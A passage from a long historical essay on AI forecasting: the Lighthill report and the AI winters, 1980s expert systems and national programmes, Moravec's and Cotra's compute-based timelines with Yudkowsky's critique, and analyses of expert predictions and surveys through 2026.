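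Lighthill's evidence included failed forecasts. In 1972 respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill answered that when people were still making such predictions, it was wise to check how the earlier ones had turned out. In this case, missed dates damaged researchers' credibility with a funder, and his correspondents' new predictions, which also went unfulfilled, did not help.

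Lighthill also made forecasts for the following twenty-five years. He expected research on automation and the brain to advance, with the first moving closer to engineering and the second to biology, and the field of AI to split between them. He reported the general view among people who studied the subject that broad systems able to learn and handle a large store of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century. That view was correct, and his forecast of a split proved partly right in the 1990s, when some specialists in machine learning avoided the name AI. He was too pessimistic about some narrow tasks. He considered machine recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach", but banks were using it on cheques before the century ended.

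Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, accepted Lighthill's support for automation and brain research but objected to his treatment of category B, which Sutherland renamed "basic" research. He wrote that its purpose was to discover and describe the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour in animals or machines, and he did not see how the applied work could flourish without it. If Sutherland was right, Lighthill had judged basic science by what it contributed to automation and brain research.

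John McCarthy of Stanford made the same complaint in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that the three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, studying problem solving independently of any application or any brain. A chess player has to look ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". McCarthy also disputed Lighthill's claim that an automatic landing system for aircraft proved that conventional engineering could outdo AI. He replied that the system had radio signals to guide it to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. A machine would need AI, he argued, to do what a pilot does when landing on an unprepared dirt strip, which is to find the strip by eye, tell it from a road and avoid the cows.

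McCarthy wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he also criticised some of the field's forecasts. Some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had believed that any ability could be fitted into them, and had published predictions of what computers would achieve by certain dates. He thought they were mistaken and wished such people would express their hopes more cautiously. He called the field only "moderately successful" so far. On chess, he refused to name a date after which failure should count as a disappointment for AI as a whole. He expected master-level play to require programs that could recognise patterns as people do. Programs later reached that level largely by searching faster, so McCarthy too had misjudged what the task required.

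The dispute reached television in June 1973, when the BBC filmed Lighthill debating McCarthy, Donald Michie and Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution. The researchers did not regain the council's support. An overview published with the archived text of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI in all but two universities. Lighthill had made no detailed funding recommendations, though he had predicted that category B would lose prestige and then funding.

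### The Mansfield Amendment and the American cuts

The main American sponsor of general AI research was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). Its spending on AI also fell in the early 1970s. Researchers in the United States had missed their predicted dates too, but Congress had meanwhile changed the rules for all military research. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but the agency continued to prefer projects with a definite military use.

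A physicist or mathematician with a Defense Department grant could lose it under this rule without having promised anything extravagant. Some of the decline in AI would therefore probably have happened even if Simon and Minsky had made no forecasts. But the quality of AI research mattered too. Mitchell mentions a Defense Department study, from about the same time as Lighthill's, that was extremely negative about the field's near-term prospects. In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Nils Nilsson says that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report both caused difficulties for basic AI research, but he does not say how much each contributed.

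Two of the cuts are easier to explain than DARPA's because the Mansfield Amendment could not have caused them. Britain had no such law, and confidence in the field fell there because of a review of its results, including its missed predictions. ALPAC reported three years before the amendment, and its reasons were the cost and quality of translations and the lack of demand for them. Researchers could therefore lose funding because of disappointing results without any change in the law, but these cases can't show what share of DARPA's cut had the same cause.

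The causes may also have reinforced each other. Under a rule requiring military relevance, applicants benefit from promising a useful machine, and officials have a reason to stop paying when it doesn't appear. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, recalled in 1982 that when money was scarce, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". In his account, the shortage helped produce the exaggeration, which then threatened the next round of funding.

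Neural-network research also lost funding because of a technical result. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and Russell and Norvig write that money for the research soon dwindled to almost nothing. Missed forecasts and military relevance had little to do with this decline.

### When the first winter began

Historians disagree about when the first AI winter started, as the accounts Muehlhauser collected show. Some put the start near 1973, with the Lighthill report and the fall in DARPA's funding. Russell and Norvig date a "dose of reality" from 1966, the year of the ALPAC report, to 1973. Nilsson calls the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985, which includes most of the supposed winter, "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total government and industry funding up even while basic research had trouble.

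Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, recalled finding "explosive growth" when he visited the MIT AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. American machine translation lost its funding in the 1960s, neural networks after 1969, and British AI after 1973. Total American spending on AI may have held up throughout, as Nilsson says. Hopes for human-level machines did fall. Muehlhauser found agreement among his sources that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was and to guard against optimistic predictions. The term "first winter" is therefore a good description of certain fields and of the mood about general intelligence,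 but a poor one of AI funding as a whole.

### Expert systems and the national programmes of the 1980s

The recovery came from expert systems. Like DENDRAL, which Lighthill had praised, they contained extensive knowledge of a single subject. Suppose one of them checks a customer's order for a computer with four disk drives. One rule adds a second controller, because one controller can run only two drives. Another adds a larger cabinet to hold it, and a third adds a power supply for that cabinet. The program stops when no more rules apply, and the order is then complete.

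The first commercially successful expert system, R1, did work of this kind for the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to figures from Russell and Norvig that Muehlhauser reproduces. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system in use. Most of these programs evidently did small jobs. Nearly every major American corporation nevertheless had its own AI group, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

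In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan under the Ministry of International Trade and Industry to build intelligent computers. The name referred to earlier generations of computers, which had used vacuum tubes, transistors and successive kinds of chip. The planners wanted machines with many processors working at once, drawing conclusions from stored facts by the rules of logic, and they hoped that people would eventually communicate with them in ordinary language. The project spent about ¥54 billion by 1992, a little over $400 million at the exchange rate of the time. It produced parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but ordinary computers had meanwhile become fast and cheap, and few customers wanted the special ones. The ministry eventually gave the software away.

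Britain answered with the Alvey Programme, named after John Alvey, who chaired the committee that proposed it. It began in 1983 with a budget of £350 million over five years. The government was to provide £200 million and industry the rest. Most of the money was for chips, software and better ways for people to use computers. After a research meeting in September 1982, AI returned under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and the programme restored the support British AI had lost after Lighthill. American companies responded to Japan by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which also combined AI with chip design and other work.

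DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Its plan tied research on chips, vision, speech and reasoning to three military demonstrations. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself across country, the Air Force an electronic assistant to advise a fighter pilot in combat, and the Navy a battle-management system to help commanders follow events and plan. This was a natural way to request funding after the Mansfield Amendment, since each line of research had a military customer. The demonstrations would also let anyone see whether the machines worked.

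The three military projects partly worked. The vehicle learned to follow roads on a test site near Denver and slowly crossed some open ground, but DARPA stopped the project in the late 1980s, when the vehicle was still far from the fast scouting DARPA had planned. The pilot's assistant ran in simulators but never entered service with fighter squadrons. The Navy's project was the most useful of the three, because it gave staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters an expert system for tracking ships' readiness and reassigning them. This task was also the closest to what expert systems already did in business.

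Mitchell attributes the failures of the decade to brittleness, meaning that programs broke down in situations their designers had not foreseen. Experts rely on common sense without noticing it, so they never put it into the rules. A program that configures computers perfectly but has no rule about doorways may specify a cabinet that won't fit through the customer's door. Adding a rule about doors fixes that case, but not similar problems with lifts, stairs or the strength of the floor. She finds similar trouble in the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing projects. A planned factory or a company's product list contains few such surprises, which helps explain why R1 saved money while getting a vehicle to drive itself over open ground was so difficult.

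### Whether the 1980s promised AGI

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mostly about expert systems that would be commercially useful in narrow fields, though he calls the evidence mixed. After examining it, he came to doubt the common account that researchers repeated the 1960s by promising human-level machines, failing, and losing their funding again.

His best evidence is that few people made the larger claim in print. A collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level machines, or something similar, between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power without much reference to expert systems. The collection may be incomplete, but if confident dates had been common in that decade, it should contain more of them.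 Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, remembered the excitement. He recalled thinking that broad intelligence might still be many years away, but that programs with an expert's judgement in one field seemed very close.

The press sometimes suggested more. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether AI researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The writer went on to describe how hard researchers found it to get even simple programs to work, and warned of the first-step fallacy by name. Readers who stopped after the first paragraph would have missed this and come away with a very different idea of the field. Two years later the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, then reported that Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank considered them largely twenty-year-old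 techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

The government programmes are harder to classify. Mitchell describes Strategic Computing as providing large funding for progress towards general AI, and the Japanese planners spoke of intelligent computers. Both programmes aimed well beyond R1. DARPA hoped that vision or speech software written for one machine would serve many others, and in that sense it was paying for general abilities. But a scouting vehicle and a program that advises pilots are specific products, and neither would need to be able to do most human work. The Fifth Generation plan came closer to promising general intelligence, although Japan committed itself to a type of computer. Muehlhauser's view fits the industry well but the national programmes somewhat less well. Neither the industry nor the programmes promised anything as broad as Simon's 1960 forecast.

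The second winter was therefore mainly a response to disappointing products and projects. Few people had predicted AGI, so it is a poor example of a failed AGI prediction. Avoiding talk of human-level machines did not protect researchers, because promises about vehicles and business software also led to disappointment.

### The warning of 1984 and the second winter

Older researchers worried that expectations were too high while the field was still receiving money. Winston said in 1982 that he feared a fad would create "romantic expectations" and end in great disappointment, as one had before. At the 1984 conference panel, McDermott described "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in AI for more than about four years. In the opening remarks that Muehlhauser quotes, he urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter," a term that came from within the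 field near the height of its commercial success.

The collapse that McDermott imagined in 1984 began with DARPA's autonomous vehicles, which "fail to roll". Mitchell applies the line to the self-driving cars that companies had promised for 2020, and it fits them well too. Machine translation researchers had a similar fear in 1984. According to Hutchins, a computational linguistics conference that year held a panel on whether "another ALPAC" might be coming, eighteen years after the original.

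The warnings did not prevent a downturn. From about 1987, companies that sold special computers for AI programs lost their customers to makers of ordinary workstations, and many expert-system firms closed or changed their business. DARPA cut AI spending within Strategic Computing and shifted the initiative's emphasis towards faster computers. Useful expert systems often stayed in use but were simply called software.

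Researchers also stopped calling their work AI, much as McDermott had imagined. Mitchell was advised in 1990 to avoid the term, which was sensible advice for a new graduate who needed work. But avoiding it also made the field's progress harder for outsiders to follow, because useful results appeared under other names while people still associated AI with the failures.

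## Dates calculated from computing power

The founders of AI had used the progress of their programs to judge how close human-level machines were. From the 1970s, a few forecasters used the price of computers instead. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extrapolated how much computing a given sum of money would buy in later years to predict when an affordable machine would match the brain.

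The roboticist Hans Moravec did most to develop this method. As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, he found that the laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, was far too slow to interpret a robot's camera images as they arrived. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed with him about what this meant, believing that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, nobody could predict when AGI would arrive from the price of computers.

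### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's, because the retina is well understood and robot-vision programs do a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. This is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

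He then argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain". The computing power that $1,000 bought had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

If a budget buys *P* instructions per second today, matching the brain takes *B*, and computing power per dollar doubles every *d* years, the same budget will buy enough to match the brain in *d* × log₂(*B*/*P*) years. Moravec wrote that AI programs typically had 500 MIPS available in 1998. If we assume for simplicity that $1,000 bought that much, computers at that price had to become 200,000 times as powerful to match the brain, which takes 17.6 doublings. They would do so in about 2016 if each doubling took 12 months, in 2024 at 18 months and in 2033 at two years. Moravec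 himself predicted the 2020s.

The weakest step is the multiplication by 100,000, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec thought Deep Blue's win over Kasparov supported his figure. Its special chips did the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. A tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the match barely tests his estimate.

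### Moravec's dates, 1974 to 1998

Moravec repeated the calculation several times, and both the brain estimate and the type of machine changed.

| Year of forecast | Brain estimate | Machine | When it would match the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² operations per second | A million linked microprocessors, built for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | A million PDP-10s | Computers costing $1 million in all | About 1988 |
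| 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations per second | A $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 |

Computing costs fell too slowly for Moravec's 1978 forecast to come true. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he expected them to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would put "human equivalence within reach". He compared AI to flight, where a clumsy design will fly if the engine is strong enough. But by the figures in his 1998 paper, 1 MIPS, slightly more than a PDP-10 provided, still cost $1,000 in 1990. A million dollars therefore bought the computing power of about a thousand PDP-10s, when his forecast required a million.

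Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast did much better. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured their speed at more than 10 trillion operations per second. The system reached the speed he had estimated for the brain, for less money than he had allowed and years before 2010.

Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicted human-equivalent computing power in a supercomputer by 2010 and in a personal computer about forty years after the book. Critics often treat the 2010 date as his prediction for AGI. In 1998 he argued that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of cheap humans were available. The two dates in the book differ because they assume different budgets. Going from $10 million to $1,000 requires the price to fall ten-thousandfold, which is about 13 halvings, or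 20 years at 18 months each. Moravec's choice of budget therefore affected the date more than his revision of the brain estimate between 1988 and 1998, which made a difference of only five years.

Moravec also used the method to explain why AI had disappointed people. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, because research groups used the gains to get cheaper and more numerous computers. He said AI research had "marked time" for those thirty years and would now speed up. In peer commentary on the paper (1998), which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies keeps online, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If it did, he suggested, it might be quicker to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec said in the same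 exchange that, besides processing power, intelligence needed terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

### Kurzweil and the effect of a wrong estimate

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought this kind of forecast to a much larger audience. By 2001 he had estimated that matching the brain would take 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would provide them in 2023. He predicted human-level AI for 2029, which left six years for software to catch up. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used similar estimates of the brain's computing power and of future hardware to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

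Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, but their predicted dates are close. Computing power grows by doubling, so even a very large error in the brain estimate moves the date by only a few years.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Doublings | Delay at 12 months each | Delay at 18 months each | Delay at 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
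| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |

Raising the estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of 1,000 adds about ten doublings, which delays the date by 15 years at 18 months each. Kurzweil's higher figure would have made his date about 11 years later than Moravec's, but he expected computers to improve faster. Much of the method's appeal is that a forecaster can be very wrong about the brain and still name roughly the right decade. This tolerance covers only errors in the numbers, and the table does not show how long it would take to find any new ideas that a machine as fast as the brain might also need.

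### Cotra's model of training

Modern AI systems learn through training, a massive process of trial and error that takes far more computing than running the finished system once. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, explained in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training costs more for bigger systems and more complex tasks. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, his colleague Cotra (2020) therefore replaced Moravec's question with the question of when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

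Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. The smallest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra raised this figure to about 10²⁸ because human designs are often less efficient than nature's, and gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. The largest anchor, about 10⁴¹, covers all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution.

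Most of the weight went to estimates in between, based on training a neural network about as capable as a brain. These estimates depend heavily on how long each trial lasts. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company might get it only after months. If each trial takes a thousand times as much computation, training takes roughly a thousand times as much in total.

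The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, or about 43 doublings, which would take 65 years at 18 months each. Cotra could not settle on one anchor, so she combined them into a probability distribution.

Moravec's calculation relied on cheaper hardware, but Cotra's model also includes better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed, and growing budgets. An error in the estimate of the computation required therefore shifts her date less. Suppose the price of an operation halves every 2.5 years. With cheaper hardware alone, a thousandfold error moves the date by 25 years. If better algorithms also halve the number of operations needed every 2.5 years, the same error moves it by 12.5 years. If budgets double every 2.5 years as well, it moves by only about eight, though spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. However, the forecaster now has to predict scientific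 progress and investment as well as chip prices.

Cotra typically assumed that algorithmic progress halved the computation needed every two to three years. OpenAI had measured a halving time of 16 months for one task, recognising images as well as AlexNet, a 2012 network. Over twenty years, halving every 2.5 years reduces the requirement by a factor of 256, and halving every 16 months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. Progress may be faster on a task that researchers already know how to do than towards a system nobody has built.

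*Biological Anchors* (Alexander 2022) reported Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Strictly, these are the chances that somebody could afford to train such a system by those dates. Cotra thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when the need for data or testing might still delay it, and underestimated the chance late in the century, when researchers would probably have found another way to build it.

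Cotra called the report a work in progress and said it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, thought it had probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers, although few people had likely read all of its more than 200 pages.

Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because progress had been surprisingly fast and she now thought that training with short trials might be enough. Part of the shift also came from lowering the bar for what counted as transformative. She said the new numbers were rough. They imply that if transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade, a much lower yearly rate than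 in the four years before 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thought calculations from computing power were worthless for dating AGI. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through an invented dialogue with Moravec and then with Open Philanthropy. He admitted to making a similar mistake in 1999, when, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when a self-improving AI would surpass humans.

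He argued that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but not the second, and they know almost nothing about the third except that it falls as knowledge grows. AGI becomes possible when the available computing power meets the requirement, so forecasters cannot find the date from a graph of available computing power alone.

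He thought the brain could not supply the missing line, because machines use computation so differently. He compared Moravec's reasoning to noticing that the brain runs on about 20 watts and expecting AGI once engineers can give a computer 20 watts. The analogy goes too far, because more computation often improves a program's answers, in both chess and neural networks, while more electricity does not. But it does show that matching one quantity in the brain is not enough to predict a date.

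Yudkowsky's historical example is harder to answer. If algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals a decade later. He found this absurd. Researchers in 2006 could not just train bigger networks, because deep ones did not work. In 2007 a winning entry in a contest to predict Netflix customers' film ratings averaged 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to turn much more computation into much better results. A smooth trend in efficiency does not account for the invention of such a method.

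He also suspected that the result of Cotra's model was partly psychological. According to a rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's median of about 2050 was thirty years from 2020. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts do not fit the rule very closely. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had used Cotra's analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less. This fairly answers the charge that the model automatically produces thirty years, but it also shows that the model leaves the date very uncertain, since careful users can disagree by 25 years.

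Karnofsky's main reply was that the anchors give a rough latest date for transformative AI. Cotra had described one expensive way to build it. By the time somebody can afford that method, somebody may have used it or found a cheaper one, so the argument does not require the future to follow Cotra's method.

The reply depends on existing methods eventually producing AGI if given enough computation. Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He suspected that the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3's level, however much computation its developers added. Language models have since gone far beyond that level, which counts against his doubt, but their developers also added new training methods, so this was not a clean test of the old design. He conceded in the dialogue that he could not consistently reject the bound and also use Cotra's model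 to show that her dates were too late. He concluded that the model provided very little information and that, independently of it, he expected AGI sooner.

Cotra's work is more useful as a soft bound on when AGI will arrive than as an estimate of the date. It gives anyone who thinks that training large networks can eventually work a reason to take AGI this century seriously, but much less reason to expect it in 2050 rather than 2035.

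### Brain-scale computers without AGI

Moravec was right that computing power mattered. In 1998 he described big computers at a factory that would process huge sets of examples, and manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines. AI companies now train and distribute models in much this way. He suggested that the factory computers might be a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots. But he predicted when human-like machines would arrive from the price of the computer needed to run them, and left out the cost of training.

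His hardware dates have also held up. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to his 1998 estimate for the brain. The comparison is loose because floating-point operations are not the same as the instructions he counted, but about $1,000 now buys roughly the computing power he predicted. That hardware alone is not enough to produce AGI. The most capable AI systems were trained on many thousands of processors at once, with methods that researchers did not have when Virginia Tech connected its Macintoshes. Kurzweil's allowance of six years for software was a guess, and he could not have worked out from the hardware trend how long the software would take.

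Near dates were not absurd, however. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) credits Cotra with anticipating the AI boom and the gains from building larger systems. He considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and describes current discussion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models based on computing power are now in the 2030s. These are newer forecasts, so they cannot show that Cotra's median was wrong or that Moravec was nearly right.

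Newer forecasting models rely less on guesses about the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead uses measurements of what AI systems can do, called time horizons, to estimate how much computation its first milestone, an automated programmer, will need. Its forecasters must still assume that more computation will keep producing more ability.

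## Ninety-five predictions and fifty years of expert surveys

Famous forecasters such as Simon and Moravec may not be typical. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for general patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the database for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Of these, 62 came from people with expertise in AI, software or a related field, and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs.

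### From statements to dates

The predictions took many forms, so Armstrong converted each into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median date from a group of experts. He left dates unadjusted if the prediction was for only a partial AI or for one far beyond human level, since the list contained about as many of each. He also had to judge whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a deadline or a range. If someone said it in 2000, the date would be 2030 as a deadline, or 2015, the midpoint, as a range.

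This made the predictions comparable but discarded their uncertainty. Good's 1970 forecast of 1994, plus or minus ten years, would be treated the same as a prediction of 1994 with no margin of error.

The experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this from research on when expert judgement works. People judge well when they repeat a task often, can break it into parts and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts AGI does it a few times at most and may wait decades for the result. People also predict steady work better than new ideas. A manager can estimate roughly how long a video game will take to finish, but mathematicians seldom say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know what needs proving. If AGI depends on new ideas, nobody knows yet what those ideas are.

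The dates disagree so much that most of them must be far off. Their average could still be useful if errors in opposite directions cancel out, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out. The errors would not cancel out if most forecasters shared a bias towards early dates, which AI Impacts thought likely because optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts.

### The cluster around twenty years

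According to a common joke, AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Such a date makes current work sound important, and the forecaster will probably have moved on or retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this pattern, with 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That is a noticeable cluster, but two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside it. AI Impacts also found weak evidence that forecasters tend to say about twenty years, but little evidence that a bias caused this.

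Armstrong and Sotala were more troubled by how similar the groups looked. The graph of experts' waiting times was almost identical to the graph for non-experts, and it also resembled the graph for 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They concluded that experts had shown no sign of adding anything to what non-experts predicted, and that recent predictions might well contain the same errors as old ones.

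Both comparisons are weaker than they seem. AI Impacts wrote in 2015 that errors in the analysis put the finding about experts and non-experts in doubt. Even a correct finding would have been hard to interpret, since amateurs may copy their dates from experts. Later surveys found differences in opposite directions. In early 2017 Toby Walsh asked when there would be a 90% chance of computers doing human jobs as well as people. AI experts said 2109, robotics experts 2118, and readers of an online article about AI 2060, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. But the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Many of LEAP's questions concern the next few years.

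The failed predictions used for comparison were skewed toward short forecasts, because a prediction could count as failed in 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 forecast that AGI was twenty years away could be included, but not one that it was sixty years away. There were also no successful predictions to compare, because AGI had not arrived. If it arrives in 2032, someone who said "twenty years" in 2012 will have been right, even though many people who gave the same interval earlier were wrong.

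### The Maes-Garreau law

Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive late in their own lifetimes because they hope it will save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy and compare the expected year of death with the predicted year of AI. Someone expected to live until 2040 would fit the law by predicting AI for 2038, but not for 2015 or 2080. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before that date to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen that close. The law therefore has little support, and AI Impacts also thought it probably had no substantial effect.

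People sometimes make the looser claim that forecasters expect to live to see AI. This test does not rule that out, but that claim would show much less about anyone's motives, because almost any 30-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits it, whatever their reasons.

### Who made the predictions

Muehlhauser raised a more basic objection when he examined 65 individual forecasts in a version of the same collection. About 70% came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five of them before 1971. Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who discussed topics such as the technological singularity on mailing lists in the 1990s, or who corresponded with people on those lists. Another 23 came from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

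Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI scientist Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier and DeepMind's Shane Legg. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, had co-founded MIRI. The people who compiled the collection also worked there, so they probably gathered the forecasts that were easiest to find from MIRI. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with contacts in machine learning would have found a rather different set.

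This weakens any conclusion about what experts do, because eighteen people who have argued about the question on the same mailing lists for years do not have independent opinions. The cluster of predictions around twenty years may partly reflect what this group believed around 2000.

The interviews also show that experts had different milestones in mind when they answered the same question, which a short survey recording only their dates would have hidden. Kruel asked about machines roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, though it might behave differently. Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

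### Fifty years of surveys

Public predictions come from people who chose to make them, while a survey can also reach researchers who would never have published a date. AI Impacts guessed that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do, and that asking a group already optimistic about AI makes the date about two decades earlier.

Michie conducted the first survey in 1972. Of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines in 20 years or less, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 (percentages are rounded). Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and puts the median at fifty years, or 2022. Michie apparently offered only five possible answers, so some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50. Nearly six in ten respondents gave dates that have now passed without such machines. The rest said only "more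 than 50" years, so no deadline can prove them wrong.

Muehlhauser knew of no other survey on the question until 2005. Such surveys then became common, and *Forecasting AI Progress* counts 19 by its publication in 2022. The table gives the date by which each group as a whole saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. The surveys define human-level AI differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable, except for the four surveys by AI Impacts.

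| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 2022 | 50 |
| Future of Humanity Institute conference, 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | about 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | 24 |

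AI Impacts asks about HLMI in nearly identical words each time, so its series is the best evidence of how opinion has changed. The 2022 median is slightly uncertain. Portfolio gives 2059, but Sarma and colleagues report that the date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which implies 2060. The results that AI Impacts published in September 2026 came from a survey in December 2024, so they don't show how researchers reacted to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

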